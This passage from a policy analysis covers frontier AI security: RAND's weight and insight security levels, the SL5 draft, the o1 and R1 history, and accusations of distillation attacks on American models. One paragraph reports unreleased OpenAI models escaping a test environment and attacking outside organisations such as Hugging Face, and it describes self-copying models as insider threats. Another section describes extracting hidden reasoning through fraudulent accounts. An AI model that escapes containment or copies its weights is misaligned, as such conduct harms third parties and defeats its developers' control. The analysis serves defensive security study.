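This changes if the stolen model speeds up the thief's own research, as Aschenbrenner warned. Suppose the gap is eight months and the stolen model makes research 25 per cent faster until the thief would have had an equal model anyway. The thief gains two months of progress and keeps them after the stolen model is obsolete. If the model doubled the speed of research, the lasting gain would be eight months. Current models probably speed up research much less than that. IFP notes that Epoch AI's tests showed no general acceleration of AI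 progress by August 2026, although Anthropic's own benchmarks did show one. The gain also depends on chips, since running thousands of copies as researchers takes far more of them than running one.

China has had mixed reasons to steal model weights. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a US government commission, argued that Chinese developers compete mainly on reach, by giving away models that are good enough for many uses. Theft has become more attractive because the best models now help with hacking, and because Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public, so a government that wants to know what it can do has to steal it. American companies also hold lists of thousands of unrepaired software flaws. If Lohn is right, withholding a model makes it more attractive to steal, and a developer that withholds more needs better security than one that sells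 access to all its models.

### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed about thirty experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and defined security levels by the attackers each one should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What they can spend | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 and a few days | Standard commercial security products |
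| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 and several weeks | Encrypted weights, kept only on servers in guarded buildings |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled staff | Up to $1 million, about 10 specialists, several months | Few copies, tight limits on access, checks on insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state groups | Up to $10 million, about 100 people, a year | Isolated storage, protections built into hardware |
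| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion, about 1,000 people, several years | A network cut off from the outside world, supervision of everyone who enters |

SL3 is the first level meant to withstand a company's own employees. The company keeps its copies of the weights in a few central places and reduces the number of people who can access them. Those people use software that lets them run the model without copying the weights, and sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. Some of RAND's experts insisted that the weights could not be safe unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, but others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

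At SL4, RAND no longer relies on software or general-purpose machines for the most important protections. Hardware must limit how fast data can leave, and the chips should keep the weights encrypted even while computing with them, a technique called confidential computing. Employees take occasional integrity tests, and the company vets its investors. RAND says this level reduces productivity and convenience significantly more than the levels below it.

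SL5 requires a completely isolated network for all weights that are not serving customers, with rules that stop even approved staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room. Protection must match what governments give their most secret material. In 2024 RAND judged that no one could yet reach SL5, that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies, and that some measures might take about five years to develop.

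RAND makes only qualified claims even for its two highest security levels. A system at SL4 can "likely thwart most" ordinary state operations, and one could "plausibly" claim that a system at SL5 would do the same against the highest-priority ones. A few of the experts thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a state that had made the theft a priority.

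### Where the companies stand

In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads the non-profit SL5 Task Force, guessed that most frontier companies had just finished SL2 and were moving towards SL3, with a few starting on SL4 measures and some well below that. She said weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own machines. A year later *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an analysis written soon after Mythos Preview appeared, put the companies at roughly SL3.

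Anthropic has published the most about measures above that level. It allows only approved programs to run on sensitive systems, which is an SL4 measure. It also limits outgoing traffic, but through the network, while SL4 requires hardware limits. Anthropic describes confidential computing as part of its plan to protect weights. OpenAI shows signs of similar work, but fewer details are public.

The companies make modest claims about their security. Under its current security standard, ASL-3, Anthropic promises strong protection against "non-state attackers", according to *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025). In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said their security would stop extremists from stealing weights. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* questioned those claims and observed that some of the companies did not even claim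 to be secure against hacker groups. IFP's judgement that well-resourced states can already steal weights is therefore consistent with what the companies have promised.

Outsiders have little way to check any of this. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits, although it credited Anthropic with committing to third-party ones. An outside estimate of "about SL3" rests mostly on what companies choose to publish and on conversations with their staff. The law adds little, as Lohn calls the security duties in California's and New York's AI laws generic. Lohn suggests that the federal government could issue binding rules, as it has for pipelines and railways. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, was still a first public draft in July.

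A company's most capable models usually exist inside the company before anyone outside sees them, often in versions without safety training that researchers use for tests. *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests that companies list all such models, assess each one, and protect the riskiest against state groups first. This would cost less than moving the whole company to SL4. It would also protect the models whose theft would do the most damage, because a model that is still internal has the longest forward-looking gap.

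### The price of the top level

RAND has become more optimistic about SL5, at least for data centers that run finished models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 facility of this kind that engineers could build now with proven technology. According to IFP, RAND puts the cost at $37–50 million for a proof of concept and $277–345 million for an enterprise-scale version. The highest figure, $345 million, is about 0.04 per cent of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in March 2026.

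The restrictions on using such a building are a bigger obstacle than its cost. It has little connection to the outside, its software stays fixed, and few people may enter, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It also protects only models that are already trained. The copies that researchers use to develop the next model would remain elsewhere, under whatever protection the company has there. IFP says that no commercial data centre is close to SL5 today. It wants the US government to build such a cluster so that a company could quickly move a dangerous model into it.

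*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of practical requirements, would have a company cut its whole development network off from the outside and keep model weights in sealed "enclaves" within it. Each enclave would occupy a single site and run only code that the company had tested and signed. Large transfers between enclaves would travel on encrypted drives, which may rule out training one model across several distant data centres. Current AI chips lack some of the protections the draft requires, and chipmakers need years to add them.

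Personnel security is the other difficulty. The draft sorts staff into five tiers, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring at each successive tier, but leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said that government clearances take too long for the industry, that many key researchers are not American citizens, and that the strict separation of teams used in secret government programmes would slow research too much. She also doubted that frontier engineers would move to the desert to work beside a data centre.

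The Task Force aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and to let a company switch it on within six months of deciding to. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, which states that contributors do not necessarily endorse it. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, AI companies on their present path will probably automate their research before they reach SL5. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, calls for a national programme to reach it sooner.

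### The AI 2027 security forecast

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario in which American and Chinese companies automate AI research within about three years. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates when each side would reach each security level and when a theft would succeed.

Dean split RAND's scale into one for weights and one for secrets. A company reaches a given level for weights if it has a 95 per cent chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from stealing its frontier model within two months. It reaches a given level for secrets if it has a 95 per cent chance of losing no more than one kilobyte, about a paragraph, of the ten most important kilobytes it produced in the past month. These definitions are stricter than RAND's, but a company that exactly met the standard for weights and faced a new attempt every two months would still have about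 a one-in-four chance of losing its model within a year, if the attempts were independent.

His main assumptions are about people. He assumed that about 1,000 employees at the leading American company had access to weights and important secrets in 2024, and that this number would grow to 2,000 by 2026. He also assumed that 0.5 per cent of them were passing information to the other side, roughly the rate among the thousand most important people on the Manhattan Project, and that the rate would peak at 1 per cent in 2026. That gives about five compromised employees at first and about 20 at the peak.

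His secrets levels lag behind his weights levels because one spy can memorise a method but not two terabytes of weights. If a company limited access to 200 people and each had a 1 per cent chance of being compromised, the chance of at least one spy among them would still be 87 per cent. With 100 people it would be 63 per cent. In the scenario, the last Chinese spy loses access in August 2027, and the American company reaches the top level for secrets only in 2028.

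| Dean's forecast in 2025 | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| American companies stay at SL2 for weights until 2026, then reach SL3 | *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly SL3 |
| China remains about six months behind | Most estimates give six to eight months |
| China starts merging its AI companies into one national effort around mid-2026 | Moonshot and Z.ai still develop and release their own models |
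| China steals the best American model in early 2027 | No such theft has become public |
| A top-priority government effort then takes the United States from SL3 to SL5 in about 12 months | The SL5 Task Force aims for 2028 or 2029 |

The forecast has done well on the state of security and on the gap, which were easier to predict because both mostly continued existing trends. Its prediction of a theft remains untested. Dean supported that prediction with anonymous polls at security workshops, where respondents largely agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030. The early-2027 date, however, comes from the scenario, in which the stolen model is already speeding up AI research. The assumed rate of spying is also doubtful, because Hall and Fuchs offered to help Moscow out of conviction, and a rate taken from their time may not fit a company whose staff China would have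 to bribe or threaten.

### Known leaks

Two leaks of model weights are publicly known. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and copies soon spread across the internet. In January 2024 the head of Mistral, a French company, confirmed that someone had leaked one of its models, which came close to GPT-4 in tests. RAND describes the LLaMA leak as an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time, and the Mistral leak as arguably another. Both companies had already shared the files with outsiders, and both have published the weights of other models. Neither leak came from the small group of companies that keep their best models closed.

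The confirmed lapses at those companies in 2026 did not involve model weights. In March, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also describes a reported breach in April, in which an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given a contractor. A group with this kind of access can use the model until the company notices, but it does not have the weights.

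Weight security also helps a developer keep control of its own models, as an incident at OpenAI shows. In July several unreleased OpenAI models broke out of their closed test environment and attacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. IFP points out that the models were still running on OpenAI's own servers, so OpenAI could shut them off and restrict access once it found out. It could not have done so if the models had copied their weights elsewhere. Thiergart and colleagues count a model that tries to copy itself as a kind of insider threat, though their first draft contains no measures aimed specifically at it.

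The public record may be incomplete, but the gap between American and Chinese models is some indirect evidence that China has not stolen the best American weights. If Moonshot had a stolen copy of the best American model, it would probably have released something better than Kimi K3 in July 2026, although a government might keep such a copy for its own hackers and tell no company about it.

### Lengthening a lead or insuring it

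If no rival is using stolen American weights, theft is not shortening the present lead of six to eight months, and better protection of the weights would not lengthen it. IFP lists weight protection among the ways to extend the lead, but its estimates of added months come from chip controls and from stopping distillation. For weights, it says only that protection would keep China from quickly erasing the lead, which makes weight security a form of insurance.

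Security measures slow the leader's own research. At the 10 per cent slowdown that Aschenbrenner accepted for his full set of measures, the leader loses about 1.2 months a year. If a theft would wipe out a lead of eight months, measures that slow research this much are worth taking only if they lower the yearly chance of a theft by at least 15 percentage points. Nobody knows how large the slowdown would be, and it would differ greatly between security levels. Keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access should slow research much less than sealing off the whole network, so these early steps are probably worth taking even if the risk of theft is small.

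This calculation assumes that the leader keeps advancing, so it understates the value of weight security to a leader that pauses. A stolen model becomes outdated as the frontier advances, but if the leader pauses for six months, the thief stays level with it throughout while working on something better. The models that might persuade a developer to pause could also automate research, which would make them the most useful to a thief. A developer that intends to use its lead for safety work therefore needs strong weight security before it slows down. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and the SL5 Task Force hopes to make its highest level of protection available in 2028 or 2029. On that schedule, OpenAI might have to decide whether to pause before it could fully protect the model that prompted the decision.

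## Guarding algorithmic insights

A stolen method can be worth more than stolen weights. RAND's July 2026 report on protecting algorithmic insights gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that had learned the technique before its inventors published it could have made every language model it trained afterward much more useful.

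Some of the insights RAND has in mind, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, apply during a model's main training. Others, including learning from human feedback, improve a model afterwards or make it cheaper to run.

### What a method is worth in months

A developer whose method needs a third of the usual compute is in the same position as one with three times the chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* accounts for this by defining effective compute as a developer's training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods.

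RAND cites an estimate that the compute language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of *k* is worth 8 × log₂ *k* months of progress, or about 13 months for a factor of three. A follower without the method would need that much ordinary improvement in its other methods to make up for it.

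The thirteen-month gap is forward-looking and assumes that the follower adds no chips. According to RAND, the compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year while methods have improved about threefold, so effective compute has grown about fifteenfold. At that pace, effective compute triples in five months. The backward-looking gap is therefore only five months, which is how long ago the leader had a third of its present effective compute.

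Estimates of the rate also differ. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites both the eight-month figure and a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that methods improve about fourfold a year. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* proposes a far higher rate for followers, who only have to match what others have already done. One commenter thought 60 was too high, partly because newer models are trained more heavily towards the benchmarks, but agreed that threefold was too low.

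| Assumed rate of progress | Months a threefold saving is worth | Months a tenfold saving is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Methods only, halving every 8 months | 13 | 27 |
| Methods only, fourfold a year | 10 | 20 |
| Methods and training compute together, fifteenfold a year | 5 | 10 |
| Catching up, sixtyfold a year | 3 | 7 |

All these figures are for a follower that never learns the method. Once it learns the method and trains a new model, that part of the gap closes. How long an insight stays valuable, which RAND calls its shelf life, depends on how soon something better replaces it and how soon someone else finds it. RAND says some insights give an advantage for only weeks, while others might for years.

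### Why methods are harder to guard than weights

A company can keep its weights on a few servers and forbid copies on laptops, but it cannot do this with its methods, because researchers need them for their work. RAND finds them in code, documents, messages, presentations and people's heads, and the same training recipe may be in all of these. A spy could steal the code, photograph a slide or persuade a researcher to talk.

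The most valuable insights can be easy to steal. Participants in RAND's workshop, which drew on 20 specialists, said that someone could give away an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism in an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A complicated training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is much harder to steal, even if it is worth less.

RAND lists 44 ways to steal insights, 38 of them from its earlier work on weights. Most of the six new ones involve watching or talking to people, such as questioning former employees, drawing secrets out of current ones in conversation and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The specialists worried most about human sources, including staff who accidentally give things away. They also thought that even amateurs could exploit former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems.

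### Secrets that left with people

Helen Toner (2026) said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that an algorithmic secret is often a few sentences long, perhaps only one, and that researchers frequently take such secrets to new employers. Toner runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

She also gave an example of theft from written conversations. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and stole proprietary information about how the company develops its technology.

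The best-known case of theft by an employee is that of Linwei Ding, the Google engineer whose copying of code Aschenbrenner cited in 2024. In January 2026 Ding became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the US Economic Espionage Act. Toner says he systematically took large volumes of confidential information in 2022 and 2023, much of it about Google's own AI chips. That makes the case weaker evidence about the theft of training methods than it first appears. Ding also took files, which leave traces that a memorised idea does not. His conviction came at least two years after the thefts, too late to protect any lead, although it may deter others.

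When staff leave with know-how, they usually do so lawfully. AI companies pay very large sums to hire researchers away from each other, and Meta hired heavily for its Superintelligence Labs in 2025. Epoch AI notes that researchers often move from the companies with the most compute to smaller ones, for example from OpenAI to Mistral, but that many move the other way. Departing researchers still remember which experiments failed, even if the company forbids them to take documents.

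This matters more for one company's lead than for the American lead over China. According to Epoch AI, junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American pay is still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living, and the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. High pay in the United States thus helps keep know-how away from Chinese companies without restrictions on staff.

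### RAND's levels for insights

RAND defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker as its security levels for model weights. Each insight level includes the measures of the corresponding weight level, partly because a model's weights reveal some of the methods behind it. The main addition is compartmentalisation, dividing the company's knowledge so that few people know all of it.

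RAND illustrates this with an imaginary Dr Chen, who prepares training data and needs to know something about another team's training recipe. The last column shows how much of the recipe a spy could get from her or her account.

| Level | Main additions | What a spy could get through Dr Chen |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Intrusion detection; private copies of AI models for internal tests | The whole recipe, since any employee can open any team's files |
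| ISL2 | Sharing on a need-to-know basis; exit procedures for departing staff | Whatever the other team has sent her |
| ISL3 | Code-named compartments, each with its own confidentiality agreement; no personal devices; software that flags unusual behaviour by staff | A summary of how the recipe responds to different data, without the recipe itself |
| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; approval by two people; limits on foreign travel and remote work; staff must report relationships | The same summary, with a hidden mark that identifies her copy |
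| ISL5 | Isolated, shielded buildings; government-style vetting; no remote work on insights; living quarters on site | The same summary, delivered by hand from people whose names she does not know |

The first two levels impose little burden, and RAND thinks many AI companies may already meet them. Staff would notice the constraints at ISL3. ISL4 and ISL5 would change how a company works, and RAND expects them to hurt productivity more than the corresponding levels for model weights, because they restrict people's daily work rather than access to one set of files. ISL5 would also bar anyone from belonging to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, even though researchers often make progress by combining ideas from several areas.

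RAND does not estimate how much any of its security levels would slow research. Its specialists broadly agreed that the top levels would be expensive but disagreed about whether the protection was worth it. No level can hide a released product from rivals, and OpenAI's o1 is the best recent example of how much they can learn from one.

### From o1 to R1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* announced o1, along with an early version for public use, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach o1 to use its chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before answering, productively. It hid those steps from users, although API customers paid for them. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, quotes the company's reasons, which included "competitive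 advantage" and wanting to be able to monitor the model's unedited reasoning without showing it to users.

That advantage was large. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated it in three steps:

1. It fitted a curve to the scores of OpenAI's earlier models, showing how performance on a test rises with training compute.
2. It found the point on the curve that matched o1's score, which gave the compute that an ordinary model would have needed to do as well.
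3. It divided that figure by the compute of GPT-4o, the model o1 was probably built on.

On a test of graduate-level science, the estimate was about nine. Across several tests and models, estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about ten, though the reasoning models probably used less than 20 per cent more training compute. These figures are rough, partly because reasoning models also do better by spending longer on each question. In a similar comparison of Anthropic's models, the extra time accounted for about half of the gain.

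If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, a tenfold saving equals 27 months of progress, or 10 months if compute grows as well. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, about four months after o1 was announced, and R1 was competitive with leading American models on several benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took a tenth of o1's training compute, though its figure for o1 is a guess. Ordinary progress in other methods could not have closed the gap so quickly, so DeepSeek must have had much the same insight.

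*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained its R1 model. The researchers first applied reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model that had not been fine-tuned. The resulting model, R1-Zero, reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages. To make R1, they trained the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning before repeating the reinforcement learning. They then trained it on a selection of good answers. Finally, they used another round of reinforcement learning to make it more helpful and less harmful.

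The reasoning stage cost the equivalent of only $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Neither figure fairly measures the cost of developing such a model. RAND notes that DeepSeek's figure for the base model left out earlier research and experiments, and that analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. However, a company that already knows which recipe works can use it cheaply.

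#### How DeepSeek got there

R1-Zero is the best evidence that DeepSeek worked the method out for itself, because it learned to reason through rewards and trial and error, without examples of another model's reasoning to copy. DeepSeek's researchers had also invented other efficient techniques. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the outputs of an early R1 built on an older model. V3's technical report dates from December 2024, so DeepSeek had a working reasoning model within about three months of o1's announcement. This suggests that its researchers were already working on the problem before the announcement.

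But OpenAI's announcement had also told competitors the two main ingredients, reinforcement learning and chain of thought, and o1's scores showed that the combination was worth a great deal of compute. RAND uses the concept of reasoning models as its example of an insight that outsiders easily notice and reverse-engineer. GCHQ kept its lead in cryptography for several years partly because few outsiders had asked the same question, whereas OpenAI's competitors all knew what question to ask from the first day.

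The evidence that DeepSeek distilled o1 is weaker. Because OpenAI hid the chain of thought, a rival could not simply collect o1's reasoning and train on it. In documents released with the peer-reviewed version of its paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek said that R1's success did not depend on training on rivals' outputs. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* reports that DeepSeek did concede that the web pages used to train the base model may have included text from OpenAI's or other companies' models. That could have mattered, because reinforcement learning needs a model that already guesses well. According to the researcher Subbarao Kambhampati, cited by Science News, if the right answer is among a model's 15 most probable answers, the training can move it to the top.

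RAND attributes DeepSeek's success partly to distillation from reasoning models, and cites the R1 paper. In the distillation that paper describes, DeepSeek trained smaller models on the outputs of its own model. Epoch AI mentions other evidence, from comparing the words and phrases that different models overuse, which suggests that DeepSeek trained first on text from OpenAI's models and later on text from Google's Gemini. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's text. It adds that distillation is unlikely to fully explain reasoning ability, because a model usually has to learn from its own attempts.

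The most likely account combines all of these. DeepSeek did the reinforcement learning itself, OpenAI's announcement showed that the approach was worth the compute, and the base model probably benefited somewhat from text on the web that American models had generated. If so, even ISL5 at OpenAI would have made little difference after September 2024, because DeepSeek did not need anything from inside the company.

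### How fast followers reproduce a method

Other cases suggest that followers need only weeks or months once they know that something works. The academics who nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein program, knew its general design but not its exact architecture or training methods. Epoch AI estimates from a chart that they scored about 80 per cent, against 90 for DeepMind, and separately estimates that they used about half as much compute. They published their work in July 2021, on the same day that DeepMind released the details.

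Anson Ho of Epoch AI has also heard a rumour, which he finds plausible, that Anthropic reproduced o1's method within about two weeks of the model's announcement. Anthropic did not release its own reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, until February 2025. If the rumour is true, a company can have a rival's method for months before it releases a product that uses it, so release dates overstate how long the secret lasted.

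OpenAI still benefited from its head start. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that o1 led Epoch AI's index for just over three months, longer than any model except GPT-4. OpenAI had probably finished developing o1 some time before announcing it, so its lead in the method was longer than the public dates suggest. Secrecy protects a method best before it is announced, when rivals do not yet know that it works. To keep the advantage longer, a company has to delay the product too, or at least say less about how it works.

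### What developers withhold

Leading developers now say little about how they build their models. Besides the chain of thought, they often withhold a model's size, its training compute and which earlier model they built it on. Epoch AI's analysts could not tell whether OpenAI had built o3, o1's successor, on GPT-4o or the later GPT-4.1, and they had no compute estimates for Google's Gemini models.

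Outsiders can still work out some of this. RAND notes that a model's outputs, speed and benchmark scores can partly reveal its architecture, and Epoch AI uses speed to estimate the size of OpenAI's smaller models. Companies that release their weights reveal more, since anyone can inspect the design. Some followers are withholding their best work too. Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024 while releasing most of the others.

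DeepSeek, by contrast, published both R1's weights and the recipe for training it. This removed most of the value of keeping o1's basic method secret, because companies that had not worked it out could now read how DeepSeek had done it. OpenAI could still hide its later refinements, but it could not control when the basic method became public.

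## Guarding model outputs against distillation

A developer can try to keep its weights and methods inside the company, but it earns money by sending outputs to customers, and a customer can train another model on those outputs. A rival can do this without a spy or a break-in, though it usually has to use false names, because the leading American companies forbid customers to build competing models from their outputs, and Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China.

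### How one model learns from another

In distillation, the teacher is the model that produces the training data and the student is the model that learns from it. A developer with a weak student goes about it roughly like this:

1. It collects or invents tasks of a kind that the student does badly, such as repairing faulty programs.
2. It sends them to the teacher, often in huge numbers, and saves the replies.
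3. It throws out bad replies, for instance by running each repaired program to see whether it works.
4. It trains the student to predict the teacher's replies one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one). Wherever the student gives the teacher's next token a low probability, training adjusts the student's weights to raise it. Developers call this stage supervised fine-tuning.
5. It usually goes on to reinforcement learning, on problems that the student attempts by itself.

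Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI notes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the original 2015 technique trained a student model to match the probability that the teacher model gave to every possible next token. If the teacher gave 60 per cent to one word and 30 per cent to another, the student learned both numbers. Customers who use a model over the internet do not get these probabilities, so Lambert prefers to call today's version synthetic data.

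How much the student improves depends partly on how many outputs its developer can collect and how much compute the developer has for training, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. But more data does not always help. Lambert says researchers have often seen a particular teacher's outputs make the student worse for no obvious reason.

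Distillers want a model's reasoning trace, the steps it writes before its answer, more than the answer. Suppose the question is how much change a customer gets from £20 after buying three books at £4.50 each. Training on the answer alone teaches the student model to write "£6.50". The trace shows the student how to multiply to get £13.50 and then subtract that from £20, steps it can use on other questions.

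*The Distillation Game* (2026) compares the effects of fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on different kinds of data. The model was tested on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and on MATH, which is harder.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
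| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

Training on reasoning traces raised the student's score on the GSM8K school problems by about 50 percentage points more than training on answers alone. On MATH the difference was between one and five points. The student started below 1 per cent on GSM8K, which is very low for a model of this kind, so much of its gain there may have come from learning to write out its working at all. A larger student that already reasons would have less to gain. Summaries of the reasoning also helped the student, but less than full traces did.

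CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists three other uses for a teacher model. A developer can have it invent practice tasks, clean errors out of existing training data, or grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, all without seeing the teacher's hidden reasoning. Grading is especially useful when a program cannot easily check the student's work, such as a large codebase translated into another programming language.

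### What hidden reasoning is worth to a rival

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (20 November 2026) describes an attempt to measure how much a rival gains from the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. Researchers trained copies of the same pretrained student model on a teacher model's work on programming and defensive security tasks. One copy learned from the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use that an ordinary user sees. Another learned from the teacher's exact reasoning traces. The researchers compared the two on cybersecurity benchmarks after fine-tuning and again after reinforcement learning.

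After fine-tuning, the student trained on the exact traces usually did better than the student trained on ordinary outputs. After reinforcement learning, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), it did better only at the largest amount of computation tested, and the student trained on ordinary outputs did better with less computation. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* specifies that this computation was spent on answering, not on training.

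OpenAI concluded that protecting the reasoning can limit how much hacking ability a rival's model picks up. The results support this conclusion for a rival that stops after fine-tuning, or that can let its model think for a long time, as an attacker with a hard target might. For other rivals, they suggest that hiding the reasoning traces helps little. This mixed result is more believable because OpenAI has a commercial reason to want a clear one. Both students learned from the teacher, so comparing them does not show how much distillation adds overall. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, also found that hiding traces protects less once the student goes through reinforcement learning.

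### The accusations

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting its hidden reasoning around the time of R1's release. In 2026 American companies began publishing figures on distillation. That September the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, made the most sweeping accusation so far in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The table also includes figures from Lambert, CNAS, TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* and The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

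| Date (2026) | Accuser | Accused | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Continuing efforts to "free-ride" on American models |
| 23 February | Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges with Claude |
| 23 February | Anthropic | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| 23 February | Anthropic | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
| By June | Google | Not named | Over 100,000 prompts in one campaign to extract reasoning |
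| September | Anthropic | Moonshot | Almost 300,000 customer requests passed to Claude in ten days |
| September | NSA, CISA and FBI | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.ai | Billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since late 2024 |
| 30 September | OpenAI | People linked to Moonshot, possibly with others | 16,000 extraction requests from over 4,000 users in July |
| 12 October | Anthropic | Z.ai | Attempts to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3 |

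Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic traced the February exchanges to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The companies reached Claude through resellers, which spread the requests over many accounts and platforms. According to CNAS, the resellers also mixed the requests with other customers' traffic. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reports that when the company released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

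In Moonshot's September case, Anthropic says the company passed its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. One query to Moonshot's Kimi models was for an analysis of surveillance footage, and Anthropic linked that query to the Chinese army. Answering customers with a rival's model makes a service look better, but it improves the company's own model only if the company also trains on the replies. Anthropic says Moonshot also recovered full reasoning traces from Claude.

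OpenAI is more cautious about what it saw in July. It says in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* that the operators manipulated exchanges with the models to bring out the protected reasoning, without breaking encryption or entering a database. Tom's Hardware quotes the company as saying that the requests were "not necessarily successful" and that it was unsure whether a single group had sent them all.

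#### How good the evidence is

The accusers are mostly competitors of the accused, and nobody has published the server logs, account records or training data that outsiders would need to check the claims. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes this about the latest claims, and adds that they mainly concern breaches of service agreements and that no court has established them.

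Moonshot denied in July that it had made Kimi K3 by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek said in 2025 that R1's success did not depend on rivals' outputs. Z.ai did not immediately answer a request for comment on Anthropic's October accusation.

The agencies' advisory is wrong, or at least seriously ambiguous, about DeepSeek. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Claude 3.7, the first model on the list, came out in February and GPT-5 in August. The agencies may mean later versions that DeepSeek issued under the same names. Either way, the list is not evidence that American models helped produce the original R1.

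Their claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 also needs qualifying. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 dates from June 2026 and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot could have used that data only in the last weeks of training. That is possible, since fine-tuning comes at the end, but the data cannot explain abilities K3 already had.

There is still good evidence that Chinese companies collected outputs in bulk, in violation of the providers' terms. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google describe similar behaviour on separate systems, and MiniMax's switch within a day is hard to explain as ordinary customer use. It is much less certain what the companies gained from those outputs.

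### What the defences have achieved

American developers are in effect experimenting with partial secrecy. They still sell access to very capable models but have become much stricter about hiding the models' reasoning.

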